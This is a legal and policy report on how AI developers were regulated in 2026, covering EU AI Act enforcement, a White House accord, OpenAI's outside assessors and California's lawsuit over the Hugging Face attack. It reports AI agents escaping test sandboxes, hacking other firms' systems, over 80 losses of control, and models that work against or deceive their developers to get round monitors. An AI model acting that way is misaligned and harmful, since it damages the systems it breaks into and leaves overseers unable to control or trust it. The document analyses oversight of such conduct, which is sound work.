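On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began, the AI Office used them to send its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office at first left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them.

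More than 30 companies had received requests by 9 October. Virkkunen confirmed that day that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which calls the requests binding. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, however, notes that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision and had not said which kind OpenAI and Anthropic received. The distinction may matter little, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for simple ones.

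The requests covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models in use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that both companies had told the Commission about the hacking incidents before making them public. The companies were therefore sharing information before anyone could fine them, though fines would become possible within days.

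Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

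Some news outlets have called this an investigation, but in November Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step. No fine or finding of a breach had become public by early December. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases it can order temporary measures sooner, such as keeping a model off the market.

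The AI Office is fairly small for this work. About 140 people worked there in spring 2026, 40 of them on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 more people as enforcement began.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Even if the Commission can fine earlier conduct, the Act may not cover the hacks. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies argue that OpenAI was testing when its agents reached Hugging Face.

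A Commission official has read the exclusion more narrowly. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This makes sense as policy, since the victim of an attack suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But the exclusion depends on when the testing takes place, and its text contains nothing about a model's effects.

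The Commission may have two better arguments. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes an agent loose in another company's live systems, even if nobody planned it. Article 55 also requires companies to reduce risks that arise from the "development" of their most advanced models, as well as from their sale and use. That would make little sense if everything before release fell outside the Act. The exclusion would not apply at all if the model under test was already on the market.

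OpenAI could therefore argue, over the Hugging Face incident, that the Act did not cover its test and that nobody could fine it in July 2026. Neither defence would help it much if the same thing happened again with a model already on sale.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk rules

For high-risk systems, however, the EU postponed the duties themselves. The rules cover AI used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, and AI built into regulated products. A provider must manage risks, keep logs, ensure that the data are good enough and arrange for human oversight.

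The first group of duties was due to start on 2 August 2026 and the second a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late and companies did not know in detail what compliance would involve. The European Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards were available, with a final deadline. The adopted law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards are not ready.

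Parliament and the member states adopted the change on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun. Companies had known about the proposal for months but could not be sure it would pass in time. A firm selling recruitment software had to either pay for compliance work that might prove unnecessary or risk being out of compliance if the change came too late.

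Companies that had not prepared for August 2026 benefited from the delay, which gave them another 16 months. Those that had prepared had already spent money on documentation and staff, and the Omnibus gave them no compensation. They may also have to redo some of the work when the standards appear. The Commission estimated that its proposals would lower compliance costs, but those savings do not include money already spent. The companies that prepared early still have safer processes and something to show cautious customers, and they will be ready in 2027. But if companies now expect deadlines to move, fewer will prepare for the next one.

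The delay also affects systems sold in the meantime. Under the original timetable, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began had to comply only if their makers later changed them significantly, except for some systems that public authorities use. If that cut-off moves with the new dates, a system sold in 2027 could avoid the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

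### State laws in New York and Illinois

American states have also staggered their AI laws. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York and Illinois have passed laws with later dates:

| State law | Duties start | Outside checks start |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A state office is to assess developers; no date set for audits |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Before 2028 | Audits begin in 2028 |

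In Illinois, developers' duties begin before the audits that verify compliance. Until the audits begin, the state must rely largely on what developers report about themselves, as the chemical industry's association did before it required outside certification. An auditor in 2028 can examine earlier work only if the developer kept good records of it.

### A duty without a sanction and a promise without a duty

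During the first year of the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company that ignored them would probably have faced no worse consequences than one that ignored a pledge to the White House. But it could not withdraw from the legal duties. Anthropic could end its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, whereas Meta remained bound by the Act after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice. Companies also owed these duties to a specific body, the AI Office, which could ask them to explain their conduct even when it could not punish a poor answer.

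A duty that carries no penalty at first can acquire one later. Once the Commission's powers took effect, a company still in breach could face a fine without having agreed to anything new. A broken voluntary pledge doesn't become punishable just because time passes. Somebody would first have to pass a law or find an existing one that covers the company's statements.

In the invented case, if a law like the AI Act in its first year had already applied in Arden, Lumen's untested release would have been unlawful and a regulator could have asked the company to explain it. The hospitals in Brook would still have had to bring their own claim for damages, though the breach might have helped them prove negligence.

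## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise about how the companies will control their most advanced AI models. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, so the accord applies to models that companies are already training and selling. Like the White House commitments of 2023, it is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording about hacking to a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

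Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Other executives came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two leaders of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all joined the 2023 commitments.

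### What the signatories promised

The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits. It does not mention stopping a release, so the last column of this table is inferred from how companies normally work.

| Layer | Who must act | Who sees the result | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and use | Engineers and managers | The internal team, the auditor and the board committee | Management |
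| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | Staff chosen by the company | The board committee | The team, if management gives it that power |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The company, which must find one, and then the auditor | The board committee | Management or the board, but not the auditor |
| An independent committee of the board | Directors | The committee, with no duty to publish | The board, through its authority over management |

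The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into other systems. The board committee must ensure that any problems the auditors find are fixed, but the signatories set no deadline. A company could therefore release a model with a known fault and fix it later. The National Law Review adds that the accord leaves open how the committee should operate and what it must do about a serious problem.

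Some boards can intervene more easily than others. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety and security committee could delay a release. Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who opposed him.

The accord's wording is weaker than this structure suggests. Connor Martin negotiated binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 1 October 2026, he notes that the signatories only "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. He thinks any government lawyer would delete "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that such a statement is false. A company with no auditor can still truthfully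 say it believes it should have one. The signatories used "will" only to promise to meet regularly and set standards.

The accord's closing sentence is firmer. The signatories call the controls and audits critical whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. On a fair reading, a company that never hired an auditor would break this commitment. But the accord has no deadlines, so until December any company could have said it was still looking for an auditor.

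The promise to meet is legally risky because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei had asked the government to waive competition rules for joint safety work. Martin thinks the companies could read Trump's signature as a hint that federal enforcers would not enforce those rules against them, but a hint would not stop a private lawsuit.

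Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. He also suggested a committee of about ten people, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On 4 October he instead announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The accord puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

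### The deadlines set in December

Administration officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House then announced the first dates, which Reuters reported:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team and an external auditor, and an announced plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls, and a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

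The companies committed to having the standards by the end of January, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, so a company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would have kept its commitment.

The controls are the most important layer, but they have no deadline. The companies need only announce "a roadmap and timeline" for them by the end of December, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The auditor is due a month before the standards, which is an odd order because the auditor may at first have nothing to measure a company against except the company's existing practices. Starting early could still be useful if the auditor can criticise the standards before the company adopts them. But by the end of January, the board committees will probably have plans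 and appointments to review and few test results.

The accord has no penalties for a company that misses one of these dates, and the December terms that Reuters reported add none. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that falsely claimed to have met a date, but one that admitted it was late would mainly face embarrassment.

A company that misses a deadline can be embarrassed only if someone notices. Outsiders will know if it fails to announce its plan for technical controls, but they may not know whether it has hired an auditor or convened its directors, because neither step has to be public. Companies can also meet some of the deadlines with little effort. AP notes that they were already doing some of what the accord describes, and a developer with an existing safety team might only have to rename it.

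### OpenAI's four outside assessors

On 16 November, before the deadlines existed, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will study its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that this work supports its commitments under the accord. OpenAI had also made a more demanding promise on 12 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

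thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives a detailed account of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
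| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, and records of its behaviour and monitoring | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own safety tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, and some researchers, for six weeks | Findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

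Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can choose what to look for within the selected run. METR had proposed a much broader survey that would include OpenAI's internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two had not yet agreed on what that would cover.

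Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can influence a report but not control its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may then explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Readers would learn that evidence was missing but could not judge it for themselves.

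The rules on conversations are stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer in advance, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

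OpenAI chose all four organisations. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI often approves individual team members and decides which employees they may meet. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power for their tests, but it is unclear whether it also pays the assessors. The White House's December statement uses the word "hire", which implies that companies will normally pay their own auditors. Goodfire's role looks the least independent because its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models, which thezvi compares to contract work. However, Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, so it is not desperate to please the company.

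### Whether this is employee-like access

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely with the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI reportedly fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages.

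OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep some secrets, since a leak of its code could help a competitor or a hacker.

Those reasons may justify the limits, but the agreements are still not what Altman promised. An employee can ask a colleague a question over lunch without the company's permission. The firings make this more serious, because staff who have just seen colleagues dismissed for sharing information may hesitate to approach an assessor through official channels. Even so, the agreements improve on what came before. The Hugging Face investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, whereas Apollo will have six people there for four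 months.

The agreements also satisfy only part of the accord. Under the accord, an outside auditor should assess whether a company's controls, including those for biological and chemical threats, are working. OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on whether models behave as their developers intend during training and internal use. A model could pass all four and still help a customer design a chemical weapon. As thezvi points out, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce hopes to come closer to such a check in early 2027 with a second assessment, which would examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

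### Anthropic and the other signatories

Anthropic pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has since given METR's researchers that level of access, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*. If this arrangement works as described, it is more demanding than the accord, which does not say what an auditor may see.

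Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the accord commits companies to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. That seems to credit the accord with pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI had made individually in September, 17 days earlier. In the accord, the companies promise only to partner with an auditor or evaluator, who could work off-site and report to the board alone. The joint promise was therefore weaker than the individual ones, perhaps because four other companies also had to accept it.

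Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI took part in the December meeting and are subject to the same dates. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and a starting point for industry-wide standards. None of the four has to publish an auditor's name or report, so a company that announces nothing may still have acted. As with the 2023 commitments, outsiders can judge only what the companies choose to disclose.

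### The test for foreign-investment agreements

Martin's former committee can let a foreign company buy an American one on condition that it reduces a security risk, for example by keeping foreign staff away from sensitive data. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin thinks the accord contains promising ideas but leaves it to others to meet those standards. The December dates, announced two months after he wrote, improve the accord on some points.

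An agreement is effective if carrying it out would reduce the risk. The accord addresses the right danger, since it calls for companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, but whether its controls will be strong enough depends on standards the companies write for themselves. Martin also doubts that companies will spend enough on safety while racing to make their models more capable. He cites reports that Anthropic lost $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, which leaves little money for work that doesn't bring in customers.

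The December dates help most with verification. Someone with access to a company's records could establish whether it had hired an auditor by December 31. Verifying that the auditor was independent would be harder, because the accord does not define "independent." Each company's own board committee is supposed to continue monitoring after that, but no outside body has a right to the committee's findings. The December meeting suggests that the White House is following progress, though it has not promised to hold another meeting or to publish what it learns.

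The accord fails on enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *Does the Nippon Steel deal reflect a new normal for foreign investment* explains that a foreign buyer accepts the committee's terms because the committee would otherwise recommend that the president prohibit the investment. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel wanted to buy US Steel, it promised to keep US Steel's headquarters in Pittsburgh, have a majority of American directors and invest heavily in its plants. AI developers do not need the government's approval to release a model, so they have no similar reason to make concessions. Sanger notes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more official approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it will help create.

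This comparison also shows how the government could abuse such power. The Atlantic Council article warns that the Trump administration seemed willing to use the Nippon Steel review for political and industrial aims that had little to do with security. A government that could block any AI model might likewise demand favours unrelated to safety. A law could reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for refusal and letting companies appeal to a court.

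### Whether voluntary rules adapt better

Supporters of the accord argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed regulation. The National Law Review makes a careful version of this argument: a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay useful longer than technical rules about how to build a model. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

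This is a good argument for general rules, but they do not have to be voluntary. Congress could require every frontier developer to have an independent auditor and let the auditors update their methods each year. That would be as flexible as the accord and would also apply to companies that preferred not to take part. Just Security made a similar point about Trump's June 2026 order, which set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. It argued that a voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".

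A voluntary agreement has the clear advantage of speed. Six companies accepted the accord in one day, and Congress could hardly have passed a law that fast. The companies could also learn things in the first few months that would improve a later law, such as how much access an auditor needs to find a hidden fault. But lawmakers would benefit only if the companies shared what went wrong, and the accord does not require them to publish anything.

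The signatories left room for legislation, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, and California passed laws in October on how to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. OpenAI had already proposed a federal framework in June and listed earlier voluntary commitments to the White House among the materials for building one.

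The 2023 commitments are the closest precedent, and they led to binding rules for a time. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked that order, and the accord does not restore its requirement to report safety tests.

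## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the enforcement of public promises

A company that falsely claims to have kept a voluntary promise, such as the White House Accord, may face a state lawsuit for deceiving the public. California is making this kind of claim against OpenAI in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, partly over what the company told the public about its safeguards.

A legal claim of this kind requires a public statement about a company's safety practice, conduct that does not match the statement, and a law against misleading the public. Such a law does not enforce the safety measure itself, so a company with no safety tests can comply by not claiming to have any.

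California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. The state need only show that members of the public "are likely to be deceived", as the California Supreme Court explained in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money. A company can break the law even with a true statement if it leaves a false impression.

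### Facts, promises and vague praise

How easily a safety statement can lead to liability depends on what kind of statement it is. Lumen, the developer in the invented case, might have made any of these:

| Kind of statement | Example | When it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "We test every model before release" | Lumen has been releasing untested models |
| Promise about the future | "We will test our next model before release" | Lumen did not intend to test it when it made the promise |
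| Vague praise | "We take safety seriously" | Rarely, because nobody can show that it is false |

The promise is the hardest of these to judge. Under California's Civil Code, a promise is deceitful if the person making it has no intention of keeping it. A message from Lumen's chief executive telling staff to skip the test, sent the week before the pledge, would be good evidence that the company did not intend to keep it. If Lumen planned to run the test when it made the pledge but dropped it a month later to save money, it broke its promise but did not lie. For the same reason, it would be hard to call Anthropic's pledge to pause deceptive just because the company later withdrew it openly.

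A promise can still become misleading over time. If Lumen left its pledge on its website for a year after it stopped testing, readers would reasonably assume the tests were continuing.

Companies often mix broad commitments, policy opinions and factual claims. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A court could not easily test that statement. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that a future in which power is widely distributed would be safer, which is an opinion about policy. A court could more easily test a claim that staff watch every agent during training, by comparing it with the company's records.

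### What the Nike case decided

Nike's shoes came from subcontractors, mostly in China, Vietnam and Indonesia. In 1993, under a memorandum of understanding with these firms, Nike took responsibility for their compliance with local rules on pay, hours, safety and the environment. From October 1996, news reports alleged that workers in the factories were underpaid, abused and exposed to toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. It said the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, and that their conditions complied with local safety laws.

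Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike on behalf of the public, claiming that these statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and was protected by the constitutional right to free speech. Two courts agreed and dismissed the case. The California Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three, according to FIRE's *NIKE, INC., et al. v. MARC KASKY*.

The constitution protects commercial speech less than political speech, and a state may ban false commercial speech. The California Supreme Court considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content to decide whether Nike's statements were commercial. Nike sold shoes, its letters to university athletic departments went to major buyers, and Kasky alleged that its press releases were also meant to influence customers. The statements described Nike's own operations, which it was in a good position to check.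 The court concluded that the statements were commercial and that Nike had to "speak truthfully" in them. Nike's views on globalisation, or on how far companies should be responsible for foreign factories, remained fully protected.

The ruling shows that a company can be sued over what it says about its own standards, but it does not establish that Nike lied, because the judges had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. Nike settled later that year by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. California courts were still citing the decision in 2025, according to the list in Go Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*.

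Kasky could not bring the same case now, because in 2004 California's voters changed the law to require that private plaintiffs have lost money or property. The attorney general is exempt from that requirement, so it is now mostly up to public prosecutors to challenge a pledge that misleads the public without costing customers anything.

Statements about AI safety fit much of the court's test. OpenAI sells access to its models, and how it tests them is a fact about its own operations. It is less clear whether the audience fits, because developers write safety documents partly for regulators and researchers. OpenAI could argue that its customers buy finished models and do not care how it runs its experiments. California could reply that a hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier has good reason to care whether the supplier can control its systems.

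### What California alleges

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants not yet named. No court has tested the allegations.

The state's case under the Unfair Competition Law is partly about deception. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly gave assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

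The complaint's introduction paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, but their exact wording will matter. A court can check whether OpenAI maintained "constant oversight", one of the state's phrases. "Appropriate safeguards" is much vaguer, and OpenAI may have sincerely believed that its safeguards were appropriate. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. This admission helps the state show what OpenAI did, but not what it had told the public.

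The alleged breach of internal policies raises a similar difficulty, because breaking a policy that nobody outside the company has read does not in itself deceive anyone. The breach would support the deception claim if OpenAI had told the public that it followed the policy. It could also show that the company knew which precautions it ought to take, which might help the state prove that the company's conduct was unfair even without a false statement.

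The complaint puts the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing at more than 80, a figure that the company itself gave to Bonta's office. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but these are cases that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). How serious the number is depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control. Disclosing fewer incidents publicly would support a claim of deception only if OpenAI had implied that its public disclosures were complete.

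The California Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has cooperated. The attorney general can demand documents and ask a judge to enforce the demand, which nobody can do under the companies' voluntary pledges.

### Why the state also claims a public nuisance

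A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not depend on any promise, so if it succeeds, California could bring a similar case against a developer that had never made any statements about safety.

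Public nuisance may be harder to prove than deception. In California's best-known recent precedent, paint makers had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. An appeals court upheld their liability in 2017, and three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The lead was already in the houses, where children could swallow it. OpenAI's agents have reportedly entered particular organisations' systems, but the wider danger to the public lies mostly in what future agents might do. California therefore needs the court to accept that repeated escapes already endanger everyone who relies on the internet.

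### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

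The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misleading communication separately could produce a far larger sum. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million in California after a court counted violations this way in a case over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

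A court order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than any money it had to pay. OpenAI could revise a voluntary policy whenever it liked, but it would need the court's permission to be released from an order, and a judge could punish it for disobeying.

NPR reports that the state wants damages, but penalties go to public funds and would not compensate Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim, and deception law might not help it much, because its loss came from the attack and not from believing OpenAI's assurances. The company's assurances and the harm are more closely connected in California's May 2026 lawsuit against the genetic testing company 23andMe, which Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data* (2026) describes. 23andMe had advertised its commitment to security, and the breach exposed the data of nearly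 7 million of its own users.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He added that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. OpenAI's argument does not answer the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own practices. It is more relevant to the nuisance claim. If careful competitors had the same problem, it would be harder to show that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable, although a whole industry can be careless.

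Other states are also pursuing OpenAI. In August, Alabama issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 14 October, eight states sued the company, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Those suits concern a product that people were already using, so the states do not have to explain why customers would care about experiments inside the company.

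Bonta was still publicising the California case a week after filing it, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No ruling was public by early December.

### What SB 53 adds

California also has a law that makes some safety promises compulsory. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

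Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and responds to serious incidents. It must also cover risks from models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

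Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer does not follow its own framework. The state does not have to show that the breach was likely to deceive anyone. If Lumen promised in its framework to get an outside test before every release and then skipped one, the missing test would be enough to establish a violation, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state would have to argue about what readers understood and whether Lumen had meant to keep its promise.

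SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The Unfair Competition Law has no such general exemption, so a company that makes an honest mistake may face less legal risk under SB 53.

SB 53 also makes breaches somewhat easier to discover. It protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general. A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. However, SB 53 does not require an outside audit of whether the developer follows its framework.

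The penalty is also small. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the framework rules cover. A developer facing a long delay could find it cheaper to break its framework and pay the penalty, though several violations would cost more.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most of the definition requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*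 concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. That may go too far, since the exclusion does not cover every safety test, but an attack that injures nobody can easily fall outside the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but accepts that more work remains.

The title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state may still be able to rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat the violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. To use SB 53's rule on frameworks, though, the state would need to identify a broken commitment in OpenAI's published framework rather than in an unpublished internal policy.

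### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. As in the Nike case, this rule applies even when a company makes the claim in a public debate. The California Supreme Court cited a 1977 case in which a federal court let the FTC act against egg producers who had denied that there was scientific evidence linking eggs to heart disease, even though the producers were responding to critics.

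On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an inquiry lets the agency gather evidence but does not mean it has found deception.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. In 2021 the US Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers in court. The FTC's usual remedy is a consent order, a settlement that often lasts 20 years. The company agrees to stop making false claims and may have to accept outside assessments. If it breaks the order, the FTC can seek large penalties.

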